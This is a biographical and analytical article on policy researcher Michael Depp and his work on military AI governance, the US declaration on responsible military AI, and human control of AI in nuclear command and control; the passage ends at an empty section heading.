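# Michael Depp: career and research on AI safety and stability at CNAS

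## Education, earlier posts and work at CNAS

Michael Depp is a policy researcher who writes about the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and the agreements governments might make to limit their dangers. By April 2023 he had joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on national security and defense policy, as a research associate. His CNAS staff page lists his subjects as the international governance of AI, the integration of AI into nuclear weapon systems, and military uses of AI. He is not the journalist of the same name who covers the television business.

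Depp is a research associate, a position below fellow at a think tank, and his biographies mention no government post. His work is of interest for its proposals and their timing. He began publishing on military AI in the months when governments were taking their first formal positions on it, and he recommended specific steps, such as how to widen support for a US-led declaration or how a working group between Washington and Beijing might function. Readers can compare these proposals with what governments later did.

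Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who both held senior posts in Democratic administrations, founded CNAS in 2007. Its staff publish reports and advise officials, and some joined from government. Depp worked on its AI Safety and Stability project. In a July 2023 overview of the project, CNAS (2023) warned that military AI could undermine stability and increase strategic risks between the United States and China.

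"Stability" here means that neither of two rival states has much to gain from striking first or is likely to start a war by accident. A new weapon can reduce stability before anyone fires it. If one government fears that its rival could disable its forces in a surprise attack, it has a reason to act early in a crisis. If both governments leave fast decisions to software, an error may start an exchange of fire before officials understand what has happened.

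"Safety" concerns whether an AI system does what its users intend and how they can find out in advance. Josh Wallin, a CNAS fellow who came from the Joint Staff at the Pentagon, worked on the safety side of the project. Lawfare's *Joshua Wallin* describes his research as strengthening the testing and verification of safety-critical AI. Safety and stability belong together because a malfunction in one state's forces can look like an attack to the other side.

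CNAS later renamed the project AI Security and Stability. Depp's staff page still had the old name in April 2025, but the project's own page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, had the new one by October. The British government had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CNAS defined the project's aim as informing government decisions on the most critical questions of AI policy.

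### From cyberspace to AI

Depp has a BA from Bard College and a master's degree from New York University, which was in international relations according to ORF America's profile, *Michael Depp*. He interned at the Korea Society and at the EastWest Institute, a non-governmental organization that ran unofficial talks between rival states, and then became program coordinator of the institute's Global Cooperation in Cyberspace program. The institute's profile from that time, also titled *Michael Depp*, said he had elementary Mandarin and listed his interests as great power rivalry, US-China relations and the effect of technology on warfare and politics, which cover all his later subjects.

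According to ORF America, Depp worked at the EastWest Institute on projects to promote cooperation in cyberspace among the United States, China and India. He also supported the norms work of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international body that proposed rules of conduct for states online. The EastWest Institute, which John Edwin Mroz founded in 1980, specialized in Track 2 talks, in which former officials and scholars discuss matters that their governments find hard to raise directly. During the Cold War it hosted the first military-to-military dialogue between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

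He also did research for the program's report on supply chains and technology nationalism, presumably *Weathering TechNationalism*, which the EastWest Institute published in 2020. The institute's *TechNationalism*, a summary of the discussions that followed, uses the word for policies that ban foreign technology or suppliers on security grounds. The main dispute at the time was over the Chinese company Huawei's equipment for 5G mobile networks. *Weathering TechNationalism* proposed that buyers and governments judge suppliers by objective measures of risk instead of by nationality. The institute presented this framework to 50 experts from nine countries, including China and the United States, in two online meetings. Many welcomed it, but several expected it to be very difficult to get the industry to apply it, and one argued that commercial incentives pulled companies away from good security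 practice.

In a statement of 7 January 2021, which the Atlantic Council (2021) reproduced, the institute's board announced that it would cease operating in its existing form at the end of the month, citing the pandemic and financial strain. It divided its programs among four other organizations. The cyberspace work went to Observer Research Foundation America (ORF America), the new Washington center of an Indian think tank, and Depp moved there too. According to ORF America, he was a junior fellow and program coordinator of its Cyberspace Cooperation Initiative from 2020 to 2022. The transfer was not announced until January 2021, so he may have moved shortly before the program did.

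By then he was already writing about AI. The parent foundation's contributor page, ORF's *Michael Depp*, lists a commentary, "Rethinking the artificial intelligence race" (26 February 2021), and a survey of 5G in the Indo-Pacific written with Nikhila Natarajan and Trisha Ray (14 April 2021). An early biography from his CNAS years, Just Security's *Michael Depp*, also lists articles in *Foreign Policy*, the *South China Morning Post*, *The National Interest*, *The Diplomat* and the Modern War Institute, without titles or dates. CNAS's fuller list adds *War on the Rocks* and *Lawfare*, which both published his work on military AI after he joined CNAS.

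### An argument about norms

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Depp wrote a background paper for ORF America titled *In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms*. In it, he asks why military operations in cyberspace kept growing while diplomats kept agreeing on rules for responsible behavior. He argues that the diplomats misdirected their efforts, because norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave, come mostly from what states do.

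The diplomacy he means took place largely at the United Nations. A Group of Governmental Experts, with a limited number of member states, produced four consensus reports in five rounds of talks from 2010, and its 2015 report proposed voluntary norms. A second group, open to all UN members, agreed on its own report after talks from 2019 to 2021. Depp objects that negotiators who need consensus tend to avoid the most dangerous subjects to make progress on easier ones. In these talks they avoided the whole subject of military cyber operations.

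Meanwhile, states were setting norms by acting. A government acquires a capability, uses it and finds legal and moral grounds for doing so. Other governments do the same, and the practice comes to look normal. In Depp's example, the United States saw immediate value in armed drones and justified their use under a 2001 act of Congress, the Constitution and the UN Charter, among other texts. Those justifications helped shape drone use elsewhere. The process can also produce restraint when states come to see a weapon as too destructive to use, as with nuclear weapons. But governments regard cyber operations as cheap, low-risk and nearly impossible to prevent, so each has reason to conduct them.

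Depp counts 34 states that had carried out cyber operations since 2005. Most of the activity was espionage and disruption, and only about 12% of attempts were more destructive. He still sees escalation overall, as hospitals and other large targets come under attack, and he cites the scholars Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who compared the trend to "a ratchet, not a pendulum." He also criticizes the American doctrine of "defend forward", under which the United States confronts adversaries in cyberspace before they reach American networks. Washington presented the doctrine as a response to Chinese and Russian campaigns, but Depp thinks it also entrenches such behavior, because other states will seek the same superiority.

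Governments that want a calmer cyberspace must therefore change their own conduct. Depp complains that published national strategies, including Australia's and France's, often endorse norms without concrete proposals for acting on them. He finds some hope in the early months of the war in Ukraine, when Russian hackers failed to disrupt Ukrainian power generation and disabled large parts of the country's internet to little effect. Other states may avoid attacking civilian infrastructure if they conclude that such attacks achieve little.

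This hopeful step is the weakest in the paper. Depp begins by listing several possible reasons why the cyber war was muted: Ukraine may have defended itself well, Russia may have kept capabilities in reserve, the effects may be hidden from the public, or cyber war may simply be harder than people thought. Only the last gives other governments much reason for restraint. If good defenses were the reason, an attacker facing a less prepared country could draw the opposite lesson.

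Negotiated texts are somewhat more useful than the paper's title implies, since they gave Depp a standard, a UN norm on critical infrastructure, by which to judge Russia's attacks. He accepts that negotiations can reinforce an existing consensus, and mentions that states were reluctant to use chemical weapons before they formally outlawed them. The paper therefore offers a way to test any written norm, by checking whether the governments that sign it change their plans and operations to match. The test applies with little change to the non-binding US declaration on military AI, which Depp took up when he joined CNAS.

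### Colleagues and joint work at CNAS

Depp's first known byline as a CNAS researcher is on a *Lawfare* essay about that declaration, published on 6 April 2023. He wrote his main essays on diplomacy by himself. He wrote about nuclear weapons with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to lead CNAS and had written *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons.

Depp also wrote with a wider group of people, many of them from the think tank's Technology and National Security Program. They included Vivek Chilukuri, who directed the program, Tim Fist, who worked on computing hardware, and Bill Drexel, who worked on AI competition with China. Another co-author, Caleb Withers, "focuses on frontier AI and national security" (CNAS, 2025), where frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Depp also wrote with Wallin, Janet Egan, Noah Greene, Sam Howell and Hannah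 Kelley.

Much of this group's joint writing concerned American domestic policy. In May 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the national priorities for AI should be. CNAS experts replied with recommendations on frontier models, including support for technical safety research and risk assessments around a model's release.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results, and it directed federal agencies to draw up standards for such tests. Depp co-wrote a CNAS response to the order with seven others, and a longer commentary with eight others for the think tank's "Noteworthy" series, in which its staff annotate official documents. Because both texts had so many authors, they are a better guide to the team's work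 than to Depp's own view of the order.

The order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI more quickly, and gave the government's AI Safety Institute a leading role in testing new models with their developers. An accompanying framework prohibited certain uses, including removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Depp again contributed to a commentary with his colleagues. The memorandum was closer to his specialties than the executive order because it dealt directly with military AI.

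Donald Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and within days ordered a new AI Action Plan. The White House science office invited public proposals, and Depp co-wrote the CNAS submission. The White House received more than 10,000 responses before it published the plan in July, so it is hard to credit any one of them with a particular line. Depp also contributed to guidance for the AI summit that France held in Paris in February 2025.

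The submission places Depp at CNAS in early 2025, about two years after his first byline there. CNAS's page for him was still online in May 2026, but with older text, so it is weak evidence that he still worked there. No biography or byline found from 2025 or 2026 gives him a later post.

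## The US declaration on military AI

On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. This non-binding text lists practices that governments should follow when their armed forces develop or use AI. Seven weeks later, in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, Depp (2023) called it a good start that could achieve nothing unless Washington persuaded other governments to support it. He wrote about it again in March 2024, after more than 50 countries had endorsed a revised version without a sentence on nuclear weapons that he valued highly.

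The first version has twelve practices, most of which restate Pentagon policy. Under the declaration, states should conduct legal reviews to ensure that their use of AI complies with international law, especially international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. Developers should keep their methods, data sources and documentation auditable so that an inspector can trace how they built a system. Testing should cover a system's whole life, and a system that keeps learning after deployment needs monitoring in case its safety features degrade. People who operate a system or approve its use need enough training to know its limits, and should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

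States should also minimize "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the bias is qualified as "unintended" because a military may want some bias, for example in software that favors air defense officers for promotion. Steene, a Pentagon official, had worked on the declaration.

Depp acknowledges that some readers would prefer narrower rules, but he regards the broad wording as a strength because many countries could easily agree to it. He also expected wide agreement on the sentence about nuclear weapons, which said that states should keep human control over all actions critical to a decision to use them. That sentence closely followed existing US policy, and no country had said it wanted to let AI control a launch.

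### A norm before a treaty

Many governments wanted something stronger than the declaration. A Group of Governmental Experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has for years discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, find and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the *American Journal of International Law*, a clear majority of states favored a binding agreement. But the group decides by consensus and had achieved little.

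Depp argues that governments can establish a norm before they agree on a treaty, by adopting shared practices while treaty talks are stuck and revising them as the technology changes. If enough states accept these practices, the practices can become the model for a treaty. He thinks this route is more likely to restrain governments, because the United States, Russia and China had all held up the negotiations and a ban would have little effect without them.

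He was answering the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), the campaign objected that the text prohibits nothing, not even weapons that target people or weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. It also called the declaration a step backwards for the United States. The country had already accepted, in a joint UN proposal with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons.

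Depp is right that a norm does not rule out a later treaty, but his reply does not address why the talks had stalled. The United States was one of the three obstacles he names, and in March 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating" a treaty. Washington was therefore offering the declaration as an alternative to a treaty, at least for the time being. Depp also does not explain why Washington left out prohibitions it had accepted elsewhere, even though a flexible text could have included them.

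His claim that norms restrain states better also needs evidence. On the day of the release, Michael Klare warned in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that any state could endorse the principles and then violate them with impunity. Depp had made a similar complaint in his paper on cyberspace.

Charles Dunlap, a retired major general and former senior lawyer in the US Air Force, criticized the declaration from the opposite side. In Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), he accepts it as a useful starting point but opposes any AI-specific treaty. He fears that Washington will turn policy preferences into limits the law does not require. American forces grew used to tight rules of engagement during two decades of counterinsurgency, and he thinks such rules could lead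 to defeat in a large war against an enemy with advanced AI.

Depp replies that this is an argument for the declaration. Developers have to build in safety from the beginning, he argues, so a government should state its standards before the weapons exist. He adds that a weapon that behaves in unintended ways or has undue bias is useless.

The reply works for reliability, since no army gains from a system that picks the wrong targets, but it is weaker on speed. Human judgment and senior review take time, and a state that skips them may field weapons sooner and fire them faster, even if some fail. Depp does not discuss that trade-off, and quotes Dunlap's key sentence only as far as "the battlefield potential of AI", omitting the part about an enemy free of self-imposed limits. The best answer to Dunlap may be that words such as "appropriate" leave commanders a great deal of freedom, but giving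 that answer means conceding much of the campaign's case.

Depp complained that a document meant to build international consensus had only one signatory. At the same summit, 57 governments, including China's, had agreed to a "Call to Action" that was much narrower. He advised the United States to begin with NATO and close allies such as Australia and Japan. At the end of October 2023, the United States had still not announced any other endorsing state.

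### The November 2023 revision

On 1 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 31 countries had endorsed the revised declaration. The total reached 47 within the month, according to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. By the endorsing states' first meeting, on 19 and 20 March 2024, there were 54 of them. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that these states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

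Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, published a week after that meeting, judged the revision broadly successful. More than half of the signatories were European, but they also included Libya, Singapore and the Dominican Republic. The new text has ten measures in place of twelve, followed by a list of commitments. The main differences are these:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
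|---|---|---|
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimize it | "Proactive steps" to minimize it |
| Records of development | Auditable | Auditable by, and transparent to, a state's own defense personnel |
| Training | Users should understand a system's capabilities and limits | The same, and training should also reduce automation bias |
| Human judgment | Part of the "appropriate care" that personnel should exercise | "Appropriate care" only |
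| Faulty systems | States should build in the ability to shut them down | This ability is one example of a suitable safeguard |
| Further talks | One of the twelve practices, and should cover arms exports | A separate commitment, with no mention of exports |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to their use | No mention |

Depp reads "proactive" as a promise to deal with bias before it appears. The word also aligned the declaration with NATO's AI principles, which already used it. He welcomes the new mention of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too much and stop using their own judgment. He considers transparency a stronger commitment than auditability alone. But Steene and Jenks make clear that it gives nobody outside a state's defense establishment any right to inspect that state's systems, so the clause does little to reassure a rival.

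Depp is too generous in regarding every change, apart from the nuclear sentence, as either an improvement or very minor. The revision removed the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, although trained users are still expected to make "context-informed judgments", and it weakened the wording on shutting down faulty systems. The promise to continue discussions, which Depp writes was abandoned, moved to the closing commitments, where the endorsing states also undertake to release appropriate information about how they carry out the measures.

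He argued that Washington should keep recruiting signatories and engage undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, because talking only to countries that already agreed would merely write down an existing norm. His top priorities were Norway and the Philippines, for military reasons. Norway was a NATO ally that had not signed, and the United States might want to base autonomous systems in the Philippines. Allied forces could find it hard to operate together if one considered the other's systems unsafe.

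### The nuclear clause and the P5

Depp writes that the nuclear sentence was removed because many signatories did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. To a government that wants to abolish these weapons, a rule about how to decide on their use can imply that some uses are acceptable. Depp finds the omission understandable and doesn't expect it to affect US policy significantly. But he still considers nuclear command and control, the system a state uses to detect an attack and order a response, one of the most consequential places to use AI.

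Depp proposes taking the removed sentence to the states that have nuclear weapons. He would start with the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which already hold regular meetings on nuclear issues. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had made a joint statement in almost the same words, and China and Russia could join it. If they refused, the other three could promote the statement among the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to put pressure on them. India, Pakistan and Israel could then sign the statement or, if that was too difficult politically, issue their own national policies, but Depp does not mention North Korea.

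In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), the researcher Lauren Kahn had also proposed a separate commitment among nuclear powers, and thought it could be an "easy win". Depp was more cautious and expected resistance from Russia, which champions nuclear systems in which the extent of human control is unclear. His fallback, the joint statement, might also meet resistance, because most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have no nuclear weapons and some of them might object to it for the same reason that others had objected to the clause.

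The second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), after the first in The Hague, took place in Seoul in September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted its "Blueprint for Action", which included a pledge to keep human control over actions concerning "nuclear weapons employment". The objection was therefore weaker than the revision had suggested, since a nuclear line could win as many supporters as the declaration had won without one. But China did not sign, and the organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Two months later, China accepted the principle of human control in a joint statement with the United States.

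The nuclear powers have been less willing to act on the subject at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the United States, Britain and France, which had already endorsed human control. Their votes make these three countries unlikely to campaign for that principle among the treaty's other members, although the votes do not mean that they had changed their minds about it.

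### The later summits and the UN talks

Support for the summits fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. The United States had signed at both earlier summits and China had signed in 2023, but neither signed this time. Other countries joined later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 states.

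The document, REAIM (2026), has much in common with the US declaration. It recommends legal reviews, rigorous testing, audit trails and training, and adds voluntary confidence-building measures such as arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It does not mention nuclear weapons, even though an expert commission set up by the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over their use.

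Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute the low count to the wider break between Washington and its allies under President Trump. Governments that are unsure of their relations with the great powers hesitate to sign principles those powers might oppose. Objections to the practices themselves, which are mostly familiar, probably don't explain the low count.

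The Spanish list includes both of Depp's priorities, Norway and the Philippines. Their governments evidently had no basic objection to this kind of text, though the list does not show that they joined the US declaration. The three other nuclear states he wanted to reach have also taken small steps on military AI, but none of these is a commitment about nuclear weapons. Israel had endorsed the US declaration by October 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña document. In June 2026 India's ambassador told a UN meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", as NDTV reported.

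That UN meeting, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, was the UN's first on military AI as a whole. The General Assembly had called for it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States did not attend, and had argued that a UN role in determining the future of AI would violate national sovereignty.

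In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) reports that many of those who did attend insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons. The attendees reached no consensus on what to do, and Russia rejected any binding measure. Most states still wanted a permanent UN process. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says such a process is likely to win broad support but unlikely to begin soon.

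Treaty talks on autonomous weapons are still slow, as Depp expected. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to develop regulations by 2028. Under the same headline, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the deal. The deal left open whether the rules would be binding.

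### The declaration's present status

The declaration was supposed to move faster, but it has stalled as well. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024. In July 2026, Just Security reported that the United States "has suspended its efforts" on the declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. Horowitz and Kahn describe the declaration's work helping other militaries as "previously done" and suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of it.

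No state, including the United States, is reported to have formally withdrawn, so the endorsements still stand. But the declaration has no secretariat or means of verification, and it relied on the United States to bring its members together. Depp warned in April 2023 that without significant American effort the declaration "could easily die on the vine".

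## AI in nuclear command and control

In January 2024, Depp and Paul Scharre published "Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability" in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They think AI could lower the risk of nuclear war if armed forces use it well and raise it if they use it badly, and they do not ask governments to keep it out of nuclear command and control. The United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must take part in a decision or action that a machine supports. Depp and Scharre wanted the Pentagon to work out what that promise required in practice and to rule out two kinds of weapon system completely.

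The benefits Depp and Scharre have in mind are better warning of an attack and a more resilient ability to retaliate. A government that trusts its sensors, and expects enough of its weapons to survive a first strike, has less reason to launch on a doubtful alarm. Depp and Scharre say little about how AI would provide these benefits. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, gives more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). His examples include predicting when missile parts will fail, planning cruise missile routes before a conflict, and continuously vetting people with access to nuclear weapons. People have time to check the AI's output in such tasks.

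AI could also weaken a state's ability to retaliate. Lin gives the example of missile submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. If AI and better sensors let one navy find another's submarines, the other state might fear a disarming strike. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, raises the same concern about submarines and mobile missile launchers in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Depp and Scharre do not discuss this danger, and no rule about human control of launches would remove it.

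### Perimeter, Petrov and the Patriot

Their first example of dangerous automation is Perimeter, a "dead hand" system that the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. When Perimeter is active, its sensors monitor for signs of a nuclear attack. If they detect one, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none arrives, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives a fairly junior officer on duty the authority to launch. Russian officials described Perimeter as "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

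Perimeter was supposed to make Soviet leaders less hasty. If they knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they could wait for better information before ordering a launch. Depp and Scharre acknowledge this purpose but argue that the system also makes it easier for an accident to end in nuclear war.

A false alarm in 1983 shows what such an accident might look like. A Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning because it showed suspiciously few missiles and the warning radars had not detected them. He correctly reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre argue that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that Petrov used. Engineers could have programmed a check against the radars, but Petrov's suspicion about the number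 of missiles depended on his idea of how a real American attack would look, which is harder to write down in advance.

The third example shows that a human in the loop is not always a sufficient safeguard, even though Petrov's case makes it seem like one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air defense systems shot down two friendly aircraft, and people were in the loop both times. The operators did not fully understand the highly automated system and were not effectively in control of it.

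Automation bias is one reason this happens. But Depp and Scharre think even an operator without it cannot watch a machine passively for hours, then suddenly notice a fault and take over correctly. They cite the crashes of Air France 447 in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAXs in 2018 and 2019 as evidence that designers must consider how people and automation affect each other. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite Depp and Scharre on automation bias and add the problem of speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. A fast nuclear system might likewise leave no time to correct an error.

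### Questions for the Pentagon

The American promise comes from the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. It requires human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre ask which actions are "critical", since the word could cover only what happens immediately around the president or also include work further down the chain of command. They ask whether an officer could simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or whether a person must first understand the data and form a judgment.

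Lin shows that the narrow reading would allow a chain of software to turn satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader, with no person in between. There would technically still be a human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information to base a decision on and would find it hard to tell whether the recommendation was reliable.

Another question is how much of the underlying data, if any, people should see beyond the algorithm's conclusion. Raw data would help an analyst catch a misreading, but not every kind of error. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic tape reproduces the sensor data of a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI system combining all those data would almost certainly have reported one. An analyst with access to the same data would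 also have seen an attack, and could have found the error only by checking outside the system.

The wording of an alert also matters. If an algorithm detects signs that a crew is fueling a missile, the label "fueling" describes what was detected, and an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that may be wrong. Lin's criteria for safer uses of AI support the plainer label, since people can verify fueling, while judgments about intent are inherently risky.

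Depp and Scharre also ask whether the person should be only a backup in case the software fails, or should help analyze information and develop options. Their doubts about passive monitoring suggest that they prefer the more active role, but they leave the answer to the Pentagon. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang more definitely propose separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorize a launch, so that a person would have to carry the information from one to the other. An error in the warning software could then not lead directly to a launch order, although a person under pressure might still accept the error.

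There are no agreed definitions or guidelines on how armed forces may use AI in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which it reviewed in July 2026. The Trump administration restated the human-in-the-loop policy in May 2026, in a report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new wording omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which removes the ambiguous word "critical", but it still does not specify which tasks need a person.

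### Two sensors and two algorithms

Under a United States rule called "dual phenomenology", two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground-based radars, must confirm a possible missile attack. A fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other because they detect different physical signs. Depp and Scharre ask whether the Pentagon should adopt a similar rule for AI, with two systems that use different algorithms and learn from different data. An enemy who fooled one system might not fool the other.

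A simple calculation, which is not in their article, shows how much the risk of simultaneous false alarms depends on whether the systems are independent. Suppose that each system has a probability p = 0.001 of giving a false alarm on a given occasion when there is no attack. If r is the correlation between their false alarms, the probability that both give one is p² + r·p(1−p). The first term is the probability that both do so by coincidence, and the second is the probability added by shared causes.

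| Correlation (r) | Chance that both systems give a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint false alarm about a hundred times as likely as it would be with independent systems. The second system would still be worth having, because it would cut false alarms to about a tenth, but it would provide far less protection than its designers might assume.

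The two systems' errors would probably be somewhat correlated. Klare and Liang point out that real data on nuclear operations are scarce, so developers would have to train warning systems on simulations. Two teams could write different software and still share the same mistaken assumptions about how an attack begins. The systems might also receive the same false input, as they would have from the 1979 tape. Requiring both to agree also raises the chance of missing a real attack, because a miss by either system would block the warning. If each independently misses one attack in 1,000, the pair will miss about two in 1,000.

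In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Saltini and Pan propose that governments set a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example one in 10 million per year, and test whether a particular combination of people, AI and other equipment stays below it. They argue that promises of human control can create a false sense of security, since nobody has shown that such promises make an accident sufficiently unlikely.

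Saltini and Pan take the regulation of civilian nuclear power as their model. By 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers estimate such risks with event trees, which trace what may follow from an initial fault. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system generates false threat data. On one branch a backup system corrects the error, and on another an operator checks the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false data become the basis for a recommendation to strike. Analysts estimate the probability of each failure, calculate the risk for every such path and add the results.

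This method would show when a human in the loop contributes little, which Depp and Scharre's approach might miss. An operator who nearly always accepts the machine's output would hardly reduce the calculated risk. But analysts would need to estimate how often operators accept false data during a nuclear crisis, and they have almost no experience to draw on. Saltini and Pan admit that the method handles human and organizational factors poorly and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the whole command system during a real crisis. An event tree may therefore be more useful for finding weak safeguards than for proving that a system meets a limit of one in 10 million.

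### Dead hands and nuclear-armed drones

Depp and Scharre want the United States to declare that it will never build a dead hand, by which they mean a system with a standing order to launch that relies partly on algorithms. They think current policy already appears to prohibit one, but that the risk is great enough to justify saying so explicitly. Another reason is that a duty officer performs Perimeter's last step, so a government could operate a similar system and still claim to have a human in the loop. Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

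The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needs a dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. Advocates also point to hypersonic missiles and other new weapons. Depp and Scharre reply that the country should strengthen its retaliatory forces. This only partly answers the argument, since surviving submarines are of little use if nobody alive has the authority to use them. Secure communications and clear rules of succession would deal with that problem more directly, without leaving any part of the decision to an algorithm.

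A dead hand may also attract governments that want to threaten their neighbors. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, start from the problem that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when the target can retaliate. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the target may assume it is a bluff. If a machine would carry it out automatically, the target can no longer count on its opponent to reconsider.

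Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

Depp and Scharre had hoped that, by explaining the risks, the United States could discourage other countries from adopting dangerous systems. The experiment suggests that some governments might want such a system precisely because it is dangerous. But survey respondents do not face a real attack, and a real government would first have to convince its opponents that the automation existed and that nobody could switch it off. Although the evidence weakens the case that an American example would restrain others, it does not affect the case against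 building an American dead hand.

The other prohibition covers nuclear-armed uncrewed craft that can return to base, such as drone bombers and undersea vehicles. Nuclear missiles are also uncrewed, but launching one is a decision to attack. A government could send out a nuclear-armed drone as a warning, or to have it in position in case it later decided to attack. The weapon would then be outside direct human control, and its operators would depend on communications links and onboard software that might fail.

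In 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone after its operators lost contact with it over Afghanistan. In 2017 a small U.S. Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact with it. If a lost drone carried a nuclear weapon, another country might capture the weapon or mistake the flight for an attack. Depp and Scharre therefore want people to have direct, physical control of nuclear weapons until someone decides to use them.

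The issue is practical for the United States because its new B-21 bomber will eventually be able to fly without a crew. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's bombers, Robin Rand, said that it would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons, but this was not official policy. Russia, meanwhile, was developing Poseidon, an autonomous, nuclear-armed underwater drone reportedly meant for retaliation against the United States. Depp and Scharre fear that Russia could also send it on patrol. However, their rule covers only craft that can return, and a one-way vehicle such as Poseidon would create many of the same dangers if it waited underwater for orders.

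### What Congress has enacted

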